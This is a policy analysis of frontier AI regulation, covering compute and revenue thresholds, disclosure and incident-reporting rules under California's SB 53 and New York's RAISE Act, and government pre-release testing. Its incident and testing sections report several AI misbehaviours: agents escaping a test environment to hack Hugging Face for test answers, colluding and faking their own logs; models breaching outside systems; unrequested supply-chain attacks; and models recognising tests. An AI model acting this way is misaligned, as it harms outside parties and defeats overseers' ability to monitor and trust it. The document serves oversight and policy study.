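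Thresholds based on training computation also miss the computation a model does when it is used. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works through a problem before answering, and such models reliably do better on many tasks when they have longer to think. If a user lets one produce 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, it does about a hundred times as much computation, but its training total does not change. A user can also run hundreds of small models together. Regulators should therefore test a model with the thinking time and tools that a determined user could afford.

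In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student with 20 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens needs only 6 × 10²³ operations by the rule of thumb, even if its teacher needed 200 times as many. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission also counts the teacher's compute. California's definition includes modifications to an existing model but does not mention distillation, so its treatment of a separately trained student is unclear. A company that distils a competitor's model without permission may not know how much compute the teacher used.

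California's text also doesn't mention abandoned training runs or the computation used to generate training data. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting teacher models and discarded branches of training, because leaving them out would let developers hide much of their work. But each addition makes the total harder to calculate and audit. Regulators would have good reason to examine developers' compute accounts if a cluster of models were reported just below a threshold.

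When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, the company that paid for training no longer controls later versions. California counts a person as a frontier developer only if they themselves use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that in the EU, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute. For the larger model in the example, that is 4 × 10²⁵ operations. These rules protect thousands of small firms and researchers who adapt existing models, but they also leave out anyone who removes a model's safeguards, which usually takes a tiny fraction of that compute. A threshold low enough to cover those people would cover nearly everyone else who modifies a model, so the original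 developer has to consider this risk before releasing the weights.

Revenue and spending tests avoid most of these technical problems but are slow to cover fast-growing companies. A start-up whose revenue passes $500 million in March 2027 does not become a large frontier developer in California until January 2028, and by then it may have released several models. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test partly avoids this delay by also counting planned spending for the current year. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, includes capital raised for AI among its company tests, which would help identify well-funded start-ups earlier. A revenue test is failing if companies with little revenue keep releasing models as capable as the leaders'.

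A capability threshold comes closest to measuring the danger itself, but someone has to test the model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it can also discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under the law. The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 is secret, so a developer has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. There are good reasons to hide the test questions, which might reveal weaknesses in government systems or let developers train for the test. There seems to be less reason to withhold a general description of the abilities that concern officials.

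If developers cannot predict whether a model will be covered, or if similar models are treated differently, the coverage rules may be flawed. The advocacy group ARI, in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents model releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI is campaigning for federal rules, so it has an interest in making the present arrangement look arbitrary, but its claim is difficult to disprove because the threshold is secret. Senator Mark Warner's proposed Secure AI Act would put a capability-based definition in the statute itself, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*.

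### Who can move the line

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold and add other benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that does not require lawmakers to reopen the Act. As of July 2026, the official text still had the original threshold of 10²⁵.

California's Department of Technology can recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. Its first annual report is due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify the result. These are good criteria for any threshold. A compute threshold gives developers advance notice because they plan their training runs, but outsiders cannot easily verify how much compute was used. Revenue is simpler and easier to check, at least for companies that publish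 accounts, while the classified benchmark does badly on all three criteria.

Under the executive order, the NSA director can reclassify models after consulting other officials and does not have to tell the public. That makes the federal threshold the quickest to adjust and the hardest to challenge. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to review the framework's thresholds at least once a year, with safeguards against excessive discretion.

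If jurisdictions revise their definitions separately, a developer could be covered in one and exempt in another for no good reason. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI develop a common definition in consultation with industry. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks and updated as models change. California has left room for this by requiring its Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition, to the extent that doing so is consistent with the purposes of the state law.

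## Getting information: safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

After deciding which developers a law covers, legislators usually start by requiring them to disclose information. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Transparency requirements are also what legislators have managed to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of proposals up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed and that the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law.

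In SB 53 the California Legislature set up several channels of information, with different recipients and deadlines.

| Information | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Annual review; material changes published with reasons within 30 days |
| Report on a new model | The public | Before or at release |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses |
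| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| Disclosure by staff | Attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company | None |

New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, was originally quite different from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment brought it into line with California's, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The main remaining difference in incident reporting is the deadline, which in New York is 72 hours after a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. Developers must report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

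### What developers publish

A published framework lets outsiders see what a developer intends to do before anything goes wrong. Under SB 53, it must cover how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also cover the risk that a model the company uses internally will get around its oversight. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted text for five years.

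The law is much less specific about how good the framework has to be. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply with a thin framework. It can also keep its more ambitious promises in a separate document. Anthropic did this in December 2025, when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The voluntary policy included a pledge to pause, which Anthropic later dropped.

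An early dispute under SB 53 was about the wording of a developer's safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant that, but if a developer can explain what its framework requires only when it releases the model, the framework is too vague to bind the developer.

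The report at each release covers what the developer found when it applied its framework to that model. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how much outside evaluators took part and the other steps it took under the framework. A smaller frontier developer only has to publish basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Either can put the information in a system card, the technical document that developers already publish with most new models, so this adds little paperwork.

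### What developers tell the state in confidence

Release reports come too late for risks that arise while a model is still inside the company. California's definition of deployment excludes internal use and giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation. The confidential summaries are meant to fill this gap. They are the state's only regular source of information on dangers from models the public doesn't know about.

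An earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish these risk assessments. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told a hearing that companies would instead send them confidentially to the Office of Emergency Services, according to a transcript from the news organisation CalMatters. The change was reasonable, because a frank account of an unreleased model could help competitors or attackers. But the public has to trust an emergency agency to understand what it receives.

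The duty is also weak because the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments it covers. A developer must only summarise "any assessment" of the risk from internal use. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI warn that this kind of rule gives companies a reason to assess less rigorously, or to skip some assessments, because they must report only what their assessments find. They recommend minimum requirements for the assessments.

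The summaries may also reach few officials. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, allows the state to pass incident reports and staff disclosures to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. That list does not include the internal-use summaries, and only officials who need to know may see them. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security, which federal agencies are better placed than states to act on.

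### When an incident counts

An incident report should tell officials about something that went wrong, whether or not the developer had foreseen it. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
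- A developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to Arnold and Llerena. Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt, so someone could steal the weights of the world's most capable model without triggering a report under the first category if no one was hurt.

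Incident reports can be very short. California requires a report to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Developers may add to a report later, and members of the public can file reports too.

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office by a deadline that depends on the harm. They have two days if their model leads to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves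 the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. For hacking, the most important difference from the state laws is that companies must report a serious breach even if nobody is injured.

### What staff can disclose

The company decides what to write in all the channels described so far, but employees can say whether it is true and whether managers ignored a warning. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a reasonable belief that the company is breaking the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

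A whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue the company, whereas only the attorney general can sue over a missing framework or incident report (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). But few people qualify, because the final text covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, according to Winshell (2025), *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The law probably doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer who notices something alarming in a server log while doing another job.

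That engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, but it only protects people who report violations of the law, and much of the worrying conduct in frontier AI is legal. Disclosures are also protected only if they go to certain recipients. These exclude journalists and, rather oddly, the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

New York's act has no equivalent whistleblower protections. Connecticut's narrower law, according to Tam, centers on internal reporting and whistleblowers. Whistleblower protection would be a poor choice as a state's only source of information, because it works only when somebody is willing to risk a career. It is most useful for checking safety frameworks and incident reports.

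### California's first year

Developers have published frameworks and reports on model releases under the public part of SB 53, but it is harder to say whether they are complying with the law. In August 2026 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

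The public cannot tell how many incident reports or internal-use summaries the Office of Emergency Services has received, because both are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. A nearly empty report would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, that developers did not report problems, or that the definition of an incident excluded most of them.

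The events of 2026 suggest that the definition is a large part of the problem. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, reviewing the law in November, wrote that models had found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and that such incidents would probably become more frequent and more serious. They say California still needs to decide how to sort incident reports and to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. They regard the law as a first step, which seems fair, although the law missed the most serious AI incidents of its first year.

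### The breaches of 2026

The best-documented case began when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in a closed environment with some of their usual safeguards turned off. A large group of agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get answers to the test. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

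People outside OpenAI learned what had happened in stages:

- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it.
- **21 July:** OpenAI said that its models were responsible, including one it had not released.
- **Early August:** OpenAI staff told a security conference that the models had collaborated through message boards, according to Fortune (2026).
- **10 August:** A state official told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.
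- **Late August:** METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that about 1,200 agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs.
- **Early September:** Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. The outside investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local. People outside OpenAI therefore cannot be sure what its managers knew before the attack. Protected disclosures by staff could help establish this. California's attorney general has also opened an investigation.

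Before METR and Redwood reported, Arnold and Llerena had analyzed whether the breach was reportable. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the models had arguably deceived OpenAI by trying to complete the test with stolen answers, but noted that the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their efforts. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, so the exception for tests that deliberately elicit deception arguably didn't apply. The hardest requirement to meet was a materially greater *catastrophic* risk, since the actual harm was so far from mass casualties.

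The faked logs make the case for deception considerably stronger than it looked in July, though they don't settle the argument about catastrophic risk. They also expose a flaw in the definition, because officials could judge whether the incident was reportable only after an investigation that no reporting law had required. Arnold and Llerena argue that the duty to report should apply before a developer has this kind of information, because reports should produce it. They would require developers to report unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed.

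Other companies had similar breaches. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Meta disclosed a breakout around the same time, and Google has also disclosed a breach. The cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer did not trigger California's law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The companies deserve some credit for disclosing incidents that the law did not require them to disclose. But a regulator does not have a working reporting system if it learns about its industry's worst incidents from a victim's announcement or a Reuters story.

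### The Medicare case and three clocks

In another 2026 incident, a model gained unauthorised access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, and the government was notified on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The legal deadlines run from the discovery of an incident or something close to it. The table shows when a report would have been due if the incident was discovered on the first or last day of August. The New York dates apply if the developer also determined that day that the incident was reportable.

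| Rule | Time allowed | Due if discovered 1 August | Due if discovered 31 August | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No, not yet in force |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 6 August | 5 September | Possibly |

Notice on 10 September would have met California's deadline only if the discovery came on 26 August or later. It would have missed the New York and EU deadlines for a discovery on any date in August.

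None of these rules clearly required a report. In California, access to a government portal is a critical safety incident only if it causes very serious harm or the model also deceives its developer in the way the statute describes. New York's definition is the same, so its law would probably not cover a similar breach in 2027 either. The EU code's category for cybersecurity breaches fits much better, but the code binds only companies that have signed it. Those companies could also dispute whether the breach was serious or whether a breach in Australia concerned the AI Office.

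Even a report filed on time would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU. None of these rules requires the developer to notify the government whose system its model entered. Australian privacy law requires the organisation holding the data to report breaches, but an organisation cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed. Requiring developers to promptly warn the owner of any system their model enters would cost them little and would probably do more good than shortening the deadlines for reporting to regulators.

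Shorter deadlines would also not speed up detection. At least 44 of the 84 days passed before the discovery, when no reporting deadline had started under any of these rules. OpenAI's August 2026 proposal to amend SB 53 addresses this. The company, which had opposed Wiener's earlier and stricter bill, asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Monitoring would lead to earlier discovery, but legislators would still have to require developers to report what they find.

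Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

### Publication, candour and the example of aviation

A wider duty to report would produce more reports, but not necessarily more honest ones. If every admission appears in the news, lawyers will write the reports and engineers may put less in writing. But other developers can repeat the same mistake if confidentiality keeps them from learning about it.

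American aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but soon found that pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

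In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over handling the reports. Its staff remove names and identifying details, look for patterns and publish warnings. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid an FAA penalty, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must report accidents immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates and publishes its findings.

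The same division could work for frontier AI. If a model tries to leave its test environment and the safeguards stop it, the developer could report this in confidence to a body that doesn't enforce the law, and be protected from penalties if it reports promptly. If a model gets into somebody else's system, that is closer to an accident, and the developer should have to notify the owner and the regulator and later publish an account. Arnold and Llerena sensibly suggest that if a full report would interfere with containing the incident, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details afterwards. The public account could omit anything that would help an attacker and still cover what the model did, when the developer noticed and who was affected.

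Public accounts of incidents also let outside experts help for free. After the Hugging Face breach, academics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors openly discussed the known facts and raised many of the questions that investigators would need to ask. They could not have done so if the facts had been available only in a confidential file at a state emergency office.

The anonymity of aviation's reporting system will be harder to copy. NASA receives reports from a huge number of pilots, controllers and mechanics, so removing a name usually hides the person. There are so few frontier AI companies that other developers could often guess which one had reported an unusual failure. An AI system might work better if it collected reports from individual engineers as well as companies, but California would then need to protect far more engineers than it does now.

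## Testing models in government institutes before release

The disclosure rules in California, New York and the EU mostly give officials a developer's own account of its models. Pre-release testing lets officials check that account while the developer can still change the model. UK AISI and CAISI do most of this testing for their governments, and both need the developer's permission.

### How a test runs

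Before testing begins, the institute and the developer have to agree on which version of the model the testers get, how long they can keep it, who sees the results and what the institute may publish. Little is public about the terms CAISI or UK AISI has accepted on any of these points.

How much the testers can learn depends heavily on the kind of access they get.

| Access | What testers can find out | What they may still miss |
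|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Whether the safeguards stop a typical user | What the model could do without them |
| Safeguards switched off | How capable the model is at dangerous tasks | Why it acted as it did |
| Reasoning visible | Whether the model suspected a test or planned to cheat | Anything the model didn't write down |
| Internal documents | How the developer trained and tested the model, and how it plans to release it | Whatever the developer left out |

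UK AISI switches safeguards off for its hacking tests. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute as saying that it "deliberately disables developer-implemented cyber-classifiers", which are separate filters that block suspicious requests. But an institute also needs to test the protected version to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

The time available for testing usually depends on the developer's launch plans. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a private non-profit that tests models' skill in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra. It narrowed its assessment and ended up with four days. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Government institutes may get longer, but they too have to prepare in advance. UK AISI took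 five months to build Zero Energy, so it could not have waited for a new model to arrive before starting.

UK AISI measures hacking skill in two main ways. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart). The institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must combine many steps into a complete attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to attack successfully. Other tests examine a model's conduct by giving an agent a task and checking whether it does things nobody asked for.

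The testers then report to the developer, which decides what to fix. After the US government reviewed GPT-5.6, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said officials would find something and OpenAI would either address it or argue that the behaviour was good, according to Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*. Altman said the company made "many changes" but did not identify any. Ideally the institute would then test the repaired model, since a fix may not work, but it can only do so if there are days left before the launch.

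Publication comes last. Some findings appear in the developer's system card, and UK AISI also publishes reports of its own.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump cancelled the first signing of an executive order on frontier models because he didn't want the federal government to slow innovation, as CBS News reported. That abandoned draft, from May, reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed on 2 June 2026 cut this to 30. Section 3, in the text filed with the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following arrangement, in consultation with other officials:

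- The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
- The NSA director decides whether a model is covered, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the CISA director and, where appropriate, others in the Department of War.
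- Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- This access is subject to appropriate requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure.
- Developers and the government work together to choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.
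- Nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing models.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still take part. A full 30 days is about 21 business days, just over the 20 that private evaluators often need. The period also ends when the developer releases the model to its first partners, which may be well before the public release. If the developer changes the model between those two releases, the order doesn't provide for another evaluation.

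Section 3 covers only hacking, so tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depend on other arrangements, such as CAISI's agreements. The section also doesn't require developers to fix the problems officials find, or officials to publish their findings. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a company couldn't sue under it if its review ran past 30 days.

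### The unpublished framework and the models it has covered

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline of 1 August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the benchmark, the framework isn't classified, but the White House has kept it from the public. When the administration announced that the tests were ready, an official did not immediately explain how the government would report results or what metrics it would use, according to *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026).

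No complete public list exists of the models officials have reviewed, because neither side has to disclose a review. GPT-5.6 went through an improvised review before the framework was ready. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the public launch at the government's request and limiting access to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with officials. Altman accepted the testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. OpenAI also said this degree of government control should not become permanent.

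Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, summed up the episode as "So much for voluntary review." OpenAI could legally have refused the request to delay, but it had just seen what might happen to a company on bad terms with the administration. On 12 June, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the government had issued the export control order that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for every user, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* recounts.

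OpenAI is confirmed to have submitted GPT-6 Astra for government testing after the framework was finished. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Altman acknowledged that the company didn't have to submit it and added, "But we of course did it." He called the process productive. The public doesn't know how long officials had the model, what kind of access they got or what they found.

Some members of Congress want to replace this arrangement with a compulsory one. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would last 30 days, could be extended once by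 another 30, and would also cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model. This is sensible because it stops an understaffed agency from blocking a model through delay, but it also means that a busy agency could let a dangerous model through.

### CAISI and UK AISI compared

The two institutes have similar legal positions but rather different resources and habits.

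| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Known coverage | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Includes OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Funding | About $15 million in 2026 | Almost six times as much |
| Staff | Fewer than a third of UK AISI's | More than three times CAISI's |
| Publication | Model assessments halted in June 2026 | Continues to publish results for named models |

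The figures for money and staff come from Transformer, which also reports that the two institutes have a memorandum of understanding to share research and model testing. The White House has since asked to be the first to test new models, so UK AISI could lose some of its early access.

CAISI used to publish detailed results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In tests of agent hijacking, where an attacker plants instructions to divert an agent from its user's task, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those running on the American models to follow the planted instructions. When testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests,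 compared with 8% for the American models.

These numbers are useful, but they concern models that were already on the market, and the results suited the US government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". Publishing a serious fault in an unreleased American model would test CAISI's independence much more, but CAISI can't do that at present. In June 2026 officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out the executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Analysts told the Journal that public findings were unlikely to resume if security agencies took more control.

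UK AISI's published results on Claude Mythos Preview show outsiders how the model's hacking skill compares with that of older models. Anthropic gave the institute early access, and the institute could compare the models on equal terms because it had run the same hacking tests since 2023, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*.

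OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same range in 2 of 10 attempts. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models precisely. By the usual 95% standard, 3 successes in 10 are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%, so the intervals overlap a great deal. The expert-level scores need similar caution. In a comparison where GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Digital Watch reports 68.6% for Mythos Preview, not the 73% in the earlier account. A three-point gap between two models means little if one model's score can differ by more than four points between reports. The results are better evidence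 that models have crossed a threshold, because no model had completed either range before.

UK AISI tested whether a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. OpenAI's cyber-classifiers were switched off for the tests. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most advanced version of GPT-5.6 (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

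The AI Security Institute (2026) published the finding on 28 September. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra on 3 September (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*), so the first customers had the model for more than three weeks before they could read the finding. OpenAI may have known about it earlier. A pre-release test can help a developer fix a model even if the report comes out later, but customers can't use the results to decide whether to use the model until they can read the report.

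### What tests miss

OpenAI, by contrast, described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Both results can be true, because a model may behave better over a wide range of ordinary work and worse in one particular situation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* rightly concludes from OpenAI's result that good behaviour in the tested settings doesn't establish that Astra will stay within its limits everywhere.

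A short test can also miss rare but serious behaviour. According to Socket, OpenAI's simulation produced 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks, or about one in 1,600. In one case the model found a service's login credential and used it to read messages on Slack, an office chat system. An institute that ran 100 similar tasks would have about a 94% chance of seeing no such flags ((1 − 1/1,600)¹⁰⁰). If customers then ran a million such tasks, they could expect more than 600. Government testers can improve their odds by choosing situations in which misbehaviour is likely, as UK AISI did with Astra, but then they can't tell from the result how often it will happen in normal use.

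Measures of hacking skill can be too high or too low. The networks in UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview had no active defenders or security monitoring, so a real company might have stopped the attack. But real criminals may have more time and better tools than the testers gave the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the common sceptical argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a test score as a forecast of damage. It doesn't show that the scores were inflated, because GPT-5.5's safeguards may have prevented some attacks and criminals may need time to learn how to use a new model.

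A clean result is harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where they think nobody is watching or controlling them, NPR reported. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Astra that this limits its alignment results. The problem makes a bad result stronger evidence than a good one. A model that breaks into a network during a test is clearly able to do so, but one that behaves well may be well behaved or may have recognised the test. Access to the model's reasoning helps, though a model may not write down everything that influences it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who is somewhat more optimistic, told NPR there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term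 goals.

Making a test more realistic makes it harder for a model to recognise, but it can also be dangerous. On 28 July UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Most cases involved Mythos 5 and the rest GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. Willison describes one case in which an agent submitted a change containing hidden instructions to somebody's software, and a second agent pretended to have reviewed the code. He found the outcome entirely unsurprising, given the internet access and the missing classifiers.

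UK AISI published an account of the incident and then, on 1 October, an update on its improved security. Later that month, CAISI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for training and testing powerful agents. The agencies advise operators to limit agents to an approved list of network destinations and to check that shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Institutes as well as companies should follow this advice. However, a sealed environment probably gives the model inside it more signs that it is being tested.

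An institute that needs a developer's permission to test may also soften its findings to get access to the next model. UK AISI's report on Astra is some evidence that this need not happen, though outsiders can't see what an institute chooses to leave out. CAISI faces pressure from politicians as well. Officials recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), and critics worry that its findings could be altered or muted in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, which could easily happen alongside the harm that critics fear.

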